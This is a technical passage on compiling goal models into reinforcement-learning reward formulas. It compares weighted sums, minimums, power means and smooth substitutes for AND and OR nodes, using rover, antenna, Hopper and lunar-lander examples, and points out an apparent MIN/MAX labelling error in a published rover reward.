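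The length of the time step has a similar effect. If the rover's software makes decisions twice as often, the rover receives its per-step penalty about twice as many times on the same route, while a one-off penalty stays the same size.

### Tracing and regenerating the formula

The main practical benefit of compiling is that every term in the reward belongs to a named goal. In the rover's generated code, a comment at the end of each line gives the goal it came from. Someone puzzled by the 3/5.5 can follow the comment to G3, "Rover avoids collisions", and then down to the sensors that measure it. Schwan and Glesner's most detailed pendulum tree has the same property. With equal weights, its reward is:

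R = ½ × (½ × upright + ½ × progress) + ½ × (½ × slow + ½ × penalty)

The first bracket belongs to the position goal and the second to the stabilisation goal.

A developer can also record each goal's value during training. The agent needs only the total, but many different situations could produce a total of 0.159, and the values of G2 to G5 show which one occurred. Without a tree, someone has to separate the reward into parts afterwards. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain the behaviour of trained agents, prompts a model to split an existing reward function into named components. The names are the model's guesses at what the developer intended each part to do, which a goal tree would have recorded.

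However, the compiler does not interpret the wording of a goal. If a developer attached the wrong sensor to "Rover should not collide with obstacles", the comment would still point to that goal and would make the error look deliberate. Tracing a term to a goal also doesn't establish that the term caused a particular behaviour, which depends on the rest of the reward and on how training went.

The other benefit is that developers can change the model and regenerate the code. If they add a fifth top-level goal, the compiler updates the total weight everywhere it appears, so they can't forget to change it somewhere. The shares of the existing goals still shrink, so the developers have to decide whether they like the new balance.

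It is unclear how much of this GO4RES already automates. In the rover's tree, the lidar leaf calls distToNearbyObj, but the compiled formula calls getNearestObjDist. In the antenna's tree, the gain leaves are 15.25 − g and 10.25 − g, but the compiled formula replaces any positive result with 0. A code generator would normally copy a leaf's snippet unchanged, so Chan and colleagues may have written at least part of these formulas by hand. They say the graphical front end is still under development. Liaskos and colleagues report that their prototype generates most of the simulator's specification and leaves a few finishing touches to the user. Schwan and Glesner trained all their goal-tree agents on environments built by their published code.

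## AND nodes and the weighted sum

Chan and colleagues use a weighted sum at AND nodes, which is looser than a strict AND. Each failed subgoal adds its share to the cost, but success on the other subgoals can make up for it, which is called compensation. The difference from a strict AND can be large for a safety goal.

### When a collision scores better

Two moments in the rover's training have the same number of vehicles near the bay, so G5 doesn't affect the comparison between them. In the fast collision, the rover is perfectly aligned and centred and has taken almost no time, but it is pressing on another car with the maximum force on the bumper scale. In the slow, safe attempt, the rover has touched nothing and nothing is near it, but its time, misalignment and distance from the centre are all at the maximum of their scales.

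| Part of the cost | Fast collision | Slow, safe attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (G9) | 0.273 | 0 |
| Proximity (G8) | 0.082 | 0 |
| Time (G4) | 0 | 0.182 |
| Alignment (G6) | 0 | 0.091 |
| Centring (G7) | 0 | 0.091 |
| Total | 0.355 | 0.364 |

The collision has the lower cost, so it gets the better reward. The table also uses the highest cost a collision can add. If the rover reverses into the car with open space in front, the radar term is 0, so the OR node outputs 0 and the collision's cost is only 0.273.

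These figures are the reward lost in a single step. The return also depends on how long each situation lasts and on whether a crash ends the episode. Still, few developers who gave safety three times the weight of anything else would expect this ranking.

Raising the weight of collision avoidance from 3 to 3.1 would reverse it, but would only change the rate of exchange between the goals. As Röpke (2026) explains in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, a doctoral thesis on agents with conflicting objectives, a weighted sum trades one objective against another at the same rate in every situation. In the rover's tree, contact has three times the effective weight of alignment, so a light bump, at 0.1 on the pressure scale, counts as much as 0.3 on the angle scale. If that scale runs to 90 degrees, the rover can offset the bump by straightening up by 27 degrees. With a higher weight on contact, it would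 have to straighten up more, but some improvement in parking would always outweigh a light enough bump.

### Balanced policies that no weights can select

Compensation also limits which policies a developer can obtain by adjusting the weights. Suppose an AND goal has two subgoals, scored from 0 to 1 with higher being better, and the agent can learn one of three policies:

| Policy | Subgoal scores | Weighted sum | Minimum |
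|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | w | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 − w | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Here w is the weight of one subgoal and 1 − w the weight of the other. Whatever w is, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. A developer who cares about both subgoals would want C, because it is the only policy that makes progress on both. No choice of weights will select C, but taking the minimum of the two subgoal scores will.

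C meets the usual standard for an acceptable policy, Pareto optimality, because no other policy does better on one subgoal without doing worse on the other. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front. If the front is drawn as a curve, a weighted sum can reach the parts that curve outwards but not the parts that curve inwards, and C is on a part that curves inwards.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, examined this problem in Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game about a submarine looking for treasure. The more valuable treasures are farther away and every step costs a point, which produces a dented front. They trained agents with 11 pairs of weights, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. Weighted sums missed policies in the dents. They also tried a Chebyshev function, which is used to minimise the largest weighted shortfall of any objective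 from its best value. This can reach the dents in principle, but agents trained with it also lost some of the solutions they had found earlier in training.

Röpke had more success with a similar function on the same game. Röpke's method recovered the whole front in most runs, which two methods based on weighted sums could not do. It sets a new target after each policy it finds, instead of stepping through a fixed list of weights, which may explain some of the difference. It often needed more training steps than a competing method that learned many policies at once. Still, the result suggests that agents can learn from a reward that depends on the worst objective.

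A bare minimum has a flaw of its own, because it ignores improvements to any subgoal except the worst. Röpke gives the example of (1, 2) and (1, 1), which have the same minimum although one is clearly better. The remedy is to add a small multiple of the sum. For two subgoals of equal weight, it looks like this:

value = min(f₁, f₂) + β(f₁ + f₂)

With β = 0.1, policy C scores 0.48 and policies A and B score 0.1 each. The minimum still decides most comparisons, and the sum breaks ties.

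In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) seek a compromise for the sake of fairness. They argue that a weighted sum can sacrifice some objectives to raise the total, while maximising the minimum is often inefficient overall. Their function sorts the objectives from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A and B score 0.3 and C scores 0.4.

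They tested this on a simulated conservation problem in which sea otters eat northern abalone and both species are endangered. An agent that used ordinary weighted sums failed to keep the two populations in balance under three pairs of weights, and agents that used the sorted weights did better. The drawback for a goal tree is that the weights no longer belong to particular goals. A weight of 0.7 applies to whichever subgoal is doing worst, so a developer can't use it to mark safety as more important than speed.

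### What random mixing changes

The case against the weighted sum is weaker if the agent can choose between policies at random. If it tosses a coin before each episode and follows A on heads and B on tails, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both subgoals. Röpke gives a similar example with traffic lights. One setting has an average delay of 10 minutes and a safety score of 9, and another has a delay of 8 minutes and a safety score of 7. Using each half the time gives an average delay of 9 minutes and an average safety score of 8. This is safer than a third setting with the same delay and a safety score of 7.5, which no weights could have selected.

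An agent may need little randomness to achieve this. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for the problems it studies, the agent can reach any point between two neighbouring optimal policies by randomising in at most one state.

However, the weighted sum gives the agent no reason to mix A and B. With equal weights, A, B and the coin toss all score 0.5. With any other weights, either A or B scores highest. The developer would have to train A and B separately and then add the coin toss.

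A more basic problem is that the coin toss never satisfies the AND goal. Every single episode fails one subgoal completely. Whether this matters depends on the order of two calculations:

- Averaging the scores over many episodes and then taking the minimum gives 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.4 for C.
- Taking the minimum in each episode and then averaging gives 0 for the coin toss and, if C performs the same way every time, 0.4 for C.

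Averaging first makes sense for goals that people judge over the long term, such as a delivery fleet's fuel use and speed over a year. It makes little sense for parking, because a rover that is straight but outside the bay on Monday, and inside the bay but sideways on Tuesday, has not parked properly on either day. Röpke also notes that policies without randomness are still preferable where people need to understand or check decisions, as with medical treatment protocols.

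### The case for the weighted sum

Despite these limits, weighted sums are by far the most popular way of combining objectives in this field, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). One reason is that a weighted sum turns several objectives into an ordinary reward, so developers can use any standard training algorithm.

The weighted sum also always gives feedback on every subgoal. If the rover straightens up while it is still far from the centre of the bay, its cost falls a little. If the node took the minimum of the subgoal scores instead, that improvement would have no effect until alignment became the worst subgoal. This problem comes up again with OR nodes.

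Many goals also trade off against each other. Most people would accept a slightly slower manoeuvre for a slightly straighter one, and a sum expresses this well. But the rate of exchange may not be constant. Röpke cites studies of travellers, farmers and water managers whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum. For example, someone might hardly mind the first few minutes of a delay but care a lot about avoiding the last few.

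*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can reach every point on a convex Pareto front. But developers rarely know the front's shape before training.

Sums are also easier to estimate from noisy data. Suppose two subgoals both have a true value of 0.5, but each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The mean of the two estimates is 0.5 on average, which is correct. The minimum should also be 0.5, but it averages 0.45 because it is 0.6 only when both estimates are high, which happens a quarter of the time. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related bias that arises when an agent optimizes a non-linear function of its returns. Because of this bias, earlier methods needed many more samples. The paper presents a method that matches the best rate known for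 ordinary reinforcement learning, where halving the error takes about four times as many samples. This disadvantage of non-linear rewards may therefore be shrinking, at least in theory.

A weighted sum can weaken the training signal when subgoals conflict. Widely used algorithms such as PPO calculate an "advantage" for each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour. If an action has an advantage of +1 for one subgoal and −0.9 for another, equal weights of 0.5 give a combined advantage of 0.05. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* measured this cancellation in several simulated tasks and found that it removed up to 50–65% of the total signal at each update.

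Some of this cancellation is correct, since an action that helps one subgoal about as much as it hurts another is close to neutral under a weighted sum. The paper proves that adding the advantages together early makes no difference as long as the policy has changed only slightly since the last round of data. The problem comes from clipping, which PPO uses to prevent large policy changes. If the action in the example has already become much more likely, its small positive total advantage is clipped and PPO makes no update. If PPO clips each subgoal separately and then adds the results, the harm to the second subgoal still pushes the policy away from the action.

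This change kept the weighted sum and, on a simulated humanoid with two objectives, improved a standard measure of the range and quality of the learned trade-offs from 1.50 to 3.76. To use it with a goal tree, the compiler would have to output each subgoal's reward separately, along with the weights. This looks feasible because the compiler already calculates those rewards on its way to the root.

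### Fulfillment Priority Logic

A developer who wants something stricter than a sum but less abrupt than a minimum can choose a point in between. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, build a small language for rewards around this idea. Each goal has a "fulfillment" from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), and an AND combines these values with a power mean:

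μₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a high value can make up for a low one. For subgoals at 0.9 and 0.1, the results are:

| p | Name | Result for (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 |
| −2 | – | 0.14 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0.30 |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 0.50 |
| towards ∞ | Maximum | 0.90 |

Two subgoals at 0.5 give 0.5 in every row. An ordinary average also gives 0.5 for (0.9, 0.1), but every mean above it in the table gives different results for the two cases. The logic allows only values of p up to 0 for AND. At these values, a single subgoal at 0 makes the result 0, as a logical AND should.

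Multiplying the values would also do this, and fuzzy logic, which deals with degrees of truth, often uses a product for AND. But a product shrinks as the number of subgoals grows. Seven subgoals at 0.9 have a product of about 0.48, while any power mean of them is 0.9. With a power mean, a developer can therefore split one goal into several without the split itself lowering the parent's value.

Grouping still matters, as it did for the antenna's weighted sum. The geometric mean of three subgoals under one AND node gives each an exponent of 1/3. If the developer puts two of them under a new AND node, their exponents drop to 1/4 each and the third's rises to 1/2.

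How much the choice of p matters depends on how strongly the subgoals compete. El Mabsout and colleagues use a toy model with two levels of effort, b₀ and b₁, each between 0 and 1:

f₀ = b₀(1 − αb₁)

f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₀)

The number α sets how much effort on one goal interferes with the other. They observe that, under competition, an ordinary average behaves more like an OR than an AND, because an agent maximizing it pursues one goal and abandons the other. If α is below 0.5, both the average and the geometric mean are highest when the agent makes full effort on both goals, so it doesn't matter which one is used. Above 0.5, the average is highest at (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the geometric mean is still highest when the goals are evenly balanced, which gives a lower total. At α = 0.75, the geometric mean is highest at (0.33, 0.33), so the total falls from 1 to 0.67. At α = 1, it is highest at (0.25,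 0.25), and the total is half of what the average would have achieved.

### Priorities without weights

A stricter AND would not by itself fix the rover's problem with collisions. If the top of the tree took the minimum of the scores, the fast collision would get 0 because of the contact, but the slow, safe attempt would also get 0 because it is completely misaligned. Both attempts fail the AND goal, so they would get the same reward.

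Fulfillment Priority Logic handles this with priority offsets. For a positive offset δ, a goal with fulfillment f counts as:

(f + δ) / (1 + δ)

This raises the bottom of the scale and leaves the top at 1. With an offset of 0.5, a goal that fails completely counts as 0.33, so it can lower the result, but not to 0. If parking position (G2) and time (G4) had this offset and collision avoidance (G3) had none, the minimum would be 0.33 for the slow, safe attempt and 0 for the collision. This would prioritize safety, and the rover would still need to do well on every goal to score near 1.

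El Mabsout and colleagues use offsets in this way for a simulated lunar lander. Getting near the landing pad has no offset. Getting very near, touching down with the legs and landing each have an offset of 0.1, and saving fuel has an offset of 0.5. Early in training, distance usually has the lowest value and is therefore the most urgent. Fuel becomes important only once the other goals are going fairly well. The agent works through the goals roughly in order, although the formula never changes.

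The definition also allows negative offsets, but these look unsafe to use as written. With an offset of −0.5, a fully met goal would count as 2, which is outside the scale. All the offsets in the published examples are positive.

A developer can also emphasise a goal by raising its value to a power. For a pendulum, El Mabsout and colleagues square the term for being upright before combining it with the term for using little force. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, so being half upright lowers the reward more than using half the available force does. They report that without the square, the agent would still learn to get the pendulum upright, but more slowly.

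### Combining long-run values instead of step rewards

A weighted sum gives the same total whether the program combines the subgoals at each step and then adds up the steps, or adds up each subgoal over the episode and then combines the totals, but with any stricter AND the order can affect the total.

Röpke describes an agent that can either collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for a reward of (0, 3). No single step does both, so the minimum of the two rewards is always 0, and an agent trained on that minimum would learn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, alternating between the two actions gives long-run totals of about 15.8 for collecting and 14.2 for delivering, while only collecting gives 30 and 0. The minimum of the totals is 14.2 for alternating and 0 for only collecting, so it correctly favours alternating.

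Fulfillment Priority Logic therefore combines long-run values. During training, the program keeps a separate estimate of each subgoal's future return and multiplies it by 1 − γ to bring it back to a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies the formula to these scaled estimates and adjusts the policy to increase the result. The training algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, extends an established method, DDPG.

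This makes the logic harder to combine with GO4RES, which compiles the tree into one number per step. Simply replacing the weighted sum in the rover's formula with a geometric mean would bring back the problem of the packages. The rover would get the worst possible reward at any step where one subgoal was at 0, even if it was making good progress on the others.

Looking only at future returns can also mislead the agent. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, an agent has already earned (10, 0) and can finish by earning either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The better choice is (0, 10), because it brings the totals to (10, 10) rather than (15, 5), but (5, 5) looks more balanced if past rewards are ignored. Siddique and colleagues solve this by including the rewards so far in what the agent observes, much as Schwan and Glesner include the number of violations left. Balanced Policy Gradient doesn't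 do this, so it could make the wrong choice. The issue is probably less serious for tasks like walking, where the agent has to meet the same goals continuously.

### Results on Hopper and other tasks

El Mabsout and colleagues tested their method on four standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each. To make the comparison fair, they judged all agents by the tasks' original rewards, even though their own agents had trained on the new formulas. The table shows how many steps of experience each method needed to reach a set score:

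| Task | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (score of 2,000) | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |
| Lunar lander (score of 200) | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, the new method needed 59% fewer steps than CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from little data.

Compensation also occurs in Hopper. Its original reward is 1 per step for staying up, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore earns about 1,000. When El Mabsout and colleagues trained agents with their algorithm but without the logic, many of the agents stood still. After 48,000 steps, the average score was about 750 without the logic and about 2,289 with it. The logic's formula gives standing still a value of 0.000038, because it requires every part of the leg to move forwards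 and a lack of movement brings the AND close to 0.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the AND, because the new formula also dropped the reward for staying up and added a speed goal for each part of the leg. A weighted sum of these new goals might also have discouraged standing still. A fairer test would keep the goals the same and change only p.

El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that the method's final performance after long training is lower than that of competing methods. The main benefit so far is faster early learning, which matters most when experience is hard to collect, as with real robots. The method is also sensitive to overoptimistic estimates, which can make a neglected subgoal look fulfilled. In a test on Hopper designed to provoke this problem, the average error after 38,000 steps was 0.627 on the scale from 0 to 1. Pulling the estimates towards the returns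 that the agent had actually received cut the error to 0.146 but added another setting to tune.

### How bad can the worst subgoal be?

A developer who sees only the combined score may want to know how badly a single subgoal could be doing. For a power mean, the worst case is that all the other subgoals are perfect and one is responsible for the entire shortfall. If the combined score is y and the other n − 1 subgoals are at 1, the definition of the power mean gives:

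n × yᵖ = (n − 1) + fᵖ

Solving for f gives the lowest value the remaining subgoal can have:

f = (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

For the geometric mean, where p = 0, the limit of this formula is yⁿ. The same reasoning works for a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. If every other subgoal is perfect, then y = wᵢfᵢ + (1 − wᵢ), so in general:

fᵢ ≥ 1 − (1 − y)/wᵢ

With equal weights, the different kinds of AND guarantee the following minimum for every subgoal:

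| Kind of AND | 2 subgoals, y = 0.9 | 2 subgoals, y = 0.5 | 4 subgoals, y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.800 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Geometric mean | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.656 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.692 |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 0.825 | 0.378 | 0.718 |
| Minimum | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

El Mabsout and colleagues illustrate their bound with two subgoals, p = −2 and a score of 0.9, and state that each subgoal must then be at least 0.38. This appears to be a mistake, because their formula gives 0.825 for a score of 0.9 and 0.38 for a score of 0.5. The 0.38 figure remains in their November 2025 revision. The theorem is unaffected, and the correct guarantee is stronger than the printed one.

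With two subgoals and a high score, the average guarantees almost as much as the power means do. The difference matters when the score is middling or there are many subgoals. An average of 0.5 is possible when one of two subgoals fails completely, but a power mean of 0.5 with p = −2 is not.

A weighted sum gives a weaker guarantee for subgoals with smaller weights, because they can fail badly without changing the total much. A leaf's cost can't exceed the root cost divided by the leaf's effective weight. In the previous section's rover example, the root cost was 0.159. Dividing by the collision leaf's weight of 0.273 gives 0.58, so the rover could have had a collision at 58% of the maximum pressure with this total. For alignment, the same division gives 1.75, which is above the maximum cost of 1, so the total puts no limit on the angle. To be sure from the total alone that alignment had not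 failed completely, the developer would need a root cost below alignment's weight of 0.091, and it is easier to record each leaf separately.

Fulfillment Priority Logic's bounds apply to long-run averages. El Mabsout and colleagues recommend them for safety-critical uses, but a subgoal with a long-run value of 0.825 could still fail completely 17.5% of the time, after discounting. A high average is not enough for a goal that the rover must never violate, such as not hitting a pedestrian. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate.

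## OR nodes and the choice of minimum or maximum

Giving an OR node the wrong label, MIN or MAX, changes the meaning of the goal. The rover example that Chan and colleagues use to explain OR nodes appears to have the wrong label.

### Which label to use

The standard rule in goal modelling is to score an OR goal as the maximum of its subgoals' values and an AND goal as the minimum. *Forward Analysis Propagation Rules*, a short guide to evaluating goal models, uses this rule. Suppose a rover may park in either of two bays, one free (1) and the other occupied (0). The maximum is 1, which is correct because the rover can park.

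With costs, the free bay has a value of 0 and the occupied bay a value of 1. The right answer is now 0, which is the minimum. The label therefore depends on both the meaning of the node and the direction of its values:

| Meaning of the node | Values are scores (higher is better) | Values are costs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Either subgoal is enough | Maximum | Minimum |
| The worst subgoal counts | Minimum | Maximum |

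The bottom row describes a strict AND. GO4RES allows both labels at any OR node, so a node drawn as an OR can act as an AND in the reward.

Subtracting every value from 1 turns scores into costs and swaps the two labels:

1 − min(a, b) = max(1 − a, 1 − b)

This makes mistakes easy. A developer may settle on the minimum while thinking about distance, and the program may then apply it to closeness.

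### The rover's proximity goal

Something similar seems to have happened at G8, the goal of keeping away from objects. Chan and colleagues choose the minimum because they want to promote "the maximum distance to the nearest detected object". The minimum of the two distances would be the distance to the nearest object, but GO4RES takes the complement of each distance before it reaches the OR node. The minimum therefore picks the smaller cost, which comes from the sensor that reports the larger distance.

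In the earlier example, the lidar distance was 0.5 and the radar distance was 0.05, so something was almost touching the front of the rover. The published formula gives these costs with each label:

| Label at G8 | Lidar term | Radar term | Cost of G8 | Cost at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (as published) | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.159 |
| Maximum | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.377 |

With the maximum, the obstacle more than doubles the penalty for the step. With the minimum, the proximity penalty would stay at 0.15 as long as the lidar reading didn't change, so the rover could creep forward until it touched the obstacle. Only the bumper leaf would then add a penalty. These figures are calculated from the formula, and how much the error would affect a trained rover is unknown.

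The minimum would be right if clearance on either sensor were enough. It isn't here, because the lidar covers the rover's surroundings and the radar covers only the front. Open space around most of the rover doesn't make up for a wall ahead. The rover has to stay clear of whatever either sensor detects, so the fact that either one can detect an obstacle doesn't justify the OR.

A developer can catch this kind of mistake before training by testing the formula on a made-up state in which one subgoal is fully met and the other has failed completely. For G8, that means a lidar distance of 1 and a radar distance of 0. The formula returns a cost of 0, the best possible value, for a rover with its front against a wall.

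### A trust weight that works backwards

The lidar's weight of 0.3 makes the problem worse. If the weight expresses distrust of the sensor, it should reduce the lidar's influence, but it increases that influence when the node takes the minimum of the costs.

The lidar term cannot exceed 0.3, and the radar term is above 0.3 whenever the radar distance is below 0.7. The lidar term is then smaller, so it sets the value of G8 whatever the lidar detects. On a 10-metre range, this happens for every object within 7 metres of the front of the rover.

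Lowering the weight further gives the lidar more influence. At a weight of w, the lidar term always sets the value when the radar distance is below 1 − w, so a weight of 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.9. At a weight of 0, the lidar term is always 0, and so is G8. In the antenna example, Chan and colleagues say that a weight of 0 gives a subtree no effect. This is true in a sum, but at this node a weight of 0 on the lidar would also stop the radar from affecting the value.

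With the maximum, the weight works roughly as intended. The lidar term could set the value only when the radar distance was above 0.7, and it could never add more than 0.3. This limit would be sensible if fog caused false lidar detections, but it would also limit the penalty for a real car beside the rover, where the radar can't detect it. A multiplier has the same effect whether it is meant to discount an unreliable measurement or an unimportant goal.

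Similar weights appear in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating requirements on measurements over time, such as "reach the bay within 20 seconds and never come within half a metre of a car". Its robustness score is positive if the behaviour meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. AND takes the minimum of its parts' scores and OR takes the maximum. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) multiplies each score by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum, as GO4RES does with costs.

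When scores can be negative, taking the minimum of weighted scores reverses the intended effect of the weights only in some cases. If an AND node has two negative scores, a higher weight lowers a score further and makes it more likely to be the minimum, so the more important requirement has more influence. If both scores are positive, a higher weight raises the score away from the minimum, so the more important requirement has less influence. Costs in GO4RES are never negative, so a node that takes their minimum always gives the more important requirement less influence.

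Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid this by treating positive and negative scores differently. They first divide each weight by the total to get its share. At an AND node, they multiply a negative score by its share and a positive score by 1 minus its share. With weights of 4 and 2, the shares are ⅔ and ⅓. If both requirements score 0.25, the adjusted scores are 0.083 and 0.167. If both score −0.25, they are −0.167 and −0.083, so the more important requirement sets the minimum in both cases.

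At an OR node, the weights express a preference between alternatives. With weights of 10 and 1, a score of 0.5 on the preferred alternative gives 0.45, and the same score on the other gives 0.045.

Applying their rule for positive scores at a minimum to G8 would multiply the lidar's cost by 0.77 and the radar's by 0.23. The sensors would swap roles, with the radar setting the value whenever the lidar distance was below 0.7. That would correct the trust weight, but a rover with open space ahead could still ignore a car at its side, because the node would still take the minimum.

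### Repairing the node

The smallest repair is to change MIN to MAX. Another is to make G8 an AND node, since the rover has to keep clear of objects both in front and all around. The weight of 0.3 would then reduce the lidar's share of the cost as usual. In the example, G8's cost would be (0.3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.95) / 1.3 ≈ 0.85, and the root cost would be 0.349. But a weighted sum lets a low cost on one subgoal offset a high cost on the other. If a car were touching the side of the rover and the front were clear, G8's cost would be only 0.23.

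The cleanest repair is probably to make G8 a single leaf, "distance to the nearest object", whose measuring code computes that distance from both sensors. In clear weather, the code could take the smaller reading. In fog, it could count an object that the lidar detects straight ahead only if the radar detects it too, while still using the lidar alone at the sides, which the radar doesn't cover. The weights in the tree would then express only priorities, but someone reading the diagram wouldn't see how the sensors are combined, because that logic would be in the code.

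### Improvements that don't register

Even when a node has the right label, a minimum or maximum uses the value of only one child. For example, with the lidar at 0.5, the published G8 has the same cost for any radar distance from 0 to 0.85.

For a goal that either subgoal can meet, this is partly what the developer wants, because a rover heading for one bay doesn't need to get closer to the other. But it can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the cost is the distance to the nearer of two free bays, and a kerb stops the rover 0.1 from the nearer one. If the rover sets off for the other bay, its cost rises and doesn't fall below 0.1 again until it is almost there. The agent can still learn to make the trip, since it is trained on the total reward over the episode, but it has to discover the whole route with little guidance from the reward.

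Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this missing signal "shadowing". They study it at AND nodes that take the minimum of scores, and argue that when all subgoals have the same score, improving any one of them should raise the combined score. Subtracting scores from 1 swaps minimum and maximum, so an OR node that takes the maximum has a corresponding problem.

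Their paper proves that there is no perfect replacement. Three properties seem desirable for an AND formula:

- The sign of the result always shows whether the agent has met the goal.
- If every subgoal scores x, the result is x.
- The formula is smooth, with no sudden changes of slope.

No formula can have all three. When two subgoals are both at 0, the boundary between failure and success, improving only one must leave the result at 0 because the other is still on the boundary. A smooth formula that doesn't respond to either subgoal alone can't respond to a tiny improvement in both, but if both rise to 0.001, the result should be 0.001.

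Varnai and Dimarogonas give up smoothness at points where subgoals tie for the lowest score. For positive scores, their formula is a weighted average in which the lowest score has the most weight. With the setting they used in their experiments, raising the second subgoal's score from 0.4 to 0.6 while the first stays at 0.4 raises the result from 0.4 to 0.437. But raising the second score further, from 0.6 to 1, lowers the result to 0.407. They prove that any formula with all the properties they wanted must have some reversal of this kind.

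They tested the formula on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, visiting each at least once every four seconds. A separate controller gave the robot no guidance, weak guidance or strong guidance towards the right solution. The table shows how many of 25 training runs in each condition found a solution that the robot could physically carry out:

| Rule for AND | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
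|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's formula | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |

Restoring the signal sped up learning, so in the successful runs the new formula met the requirement 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. But without guidance, it also led more runs to a solution that needed the robot to exceed its speed limit. This single simple task doesn't establish which rule is better in general, but it shows that a rule with more feedback can lead the agent toward the wrong solution.

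Plain minimum and maximum remain common despite these problems. Zhao and Campos used them in a goal language they developed at Microsoft and described in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (2021). They acknowledged that the least robust subgoal caps the score of the whole system and planned to try alternatives. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) also uses the plain versions.

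### Smooth substitutes

Most of the work on replacing minimum and maximum comes from motion planning, where a program searches for a good path using the slope of the score. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, analyse two widely used formulas:

smooth min = −(1/k) × log(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₙ))

smooth max = (a₁e^(ka₁) + … + aₙe^(kaₙ)) / (e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₙ))

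A larger sharpness parameter k brings the result closer to the true minimum or maximum, but the exponentials can become too large to calculate reliably. Han and colleagues prove that the approximation error can't be eliminated in general.

Smoothness matters less in ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm such as PPO doesn't calculate the slope of the reward, so a corner in the formula does little harm. For a goal tree, the main reason to replace the minimum would be to restore the missing signal.

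To compare the options, suppose an OR node has costs of 0.1 and 0.6, and the 0.6 then improves to 0.5:

| Rule for the OR node | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 10 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 2 | −0.057 | −0.086 | 0.029 |
| Geometric mean | 0.245 | 0.224 | 0.021 |
| Ordinary average | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.050 |

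The smooth minimum is accurate at k = 10 but restores almost no signal. Lowering k to 2 gives a clear signal but makes the cost negative, so an agent could gain by prolonging the episode. A developer could prevent this by adding a constant, but the constant would itself penalize every step.

The ordinary average has the strongest signal but no longer represents an OR. If the rover is on a straight line between two bays, moving toward one takes it equally far from the other, so the average distance never changes and the rover has no incentive to choose either.

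The geometric mean, one of the power means from the previous section, looks more promising. If any cost is 0, the result is 0, so it behaves like an OR. Between the two bays, it is highest at the midpoint and falls towards each bay. It distorts the goal slightly, because a rover that stops just short of the centre of a bay gets a lower cost if the other bay is nearby, even though it needs only one.

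The smooth maximum has its own flaw, in that improving the weaker alternative can lower the result. With k = 10, scores of 1 and 0 give almost exactly 1, but scores of 1 and 0.8 give 0.976.

Han and colleagues avoid approximation by adding extra variables to the planning program. To check whether the best alternative scores at least 0.5, for example, the program looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and give a weighted average score of at least 0.5. Such weights exist only if at least one alternative reaches 0.5. The technique doesn't apply directly to a compiled reward, because it needs a planner that can choose the weights along with the path.

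The arithmetic-geometric mean, which did badly in Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiment, has done better in planning. Ahmad's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, illustrates its appeal with two robots that must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 metres away throughout. The other stays 5 metres away except for one moment at 1.01 metres. The minimum gives both robots a score of 0.01, whereas an average gives the second a higher score because it is much safer overall.

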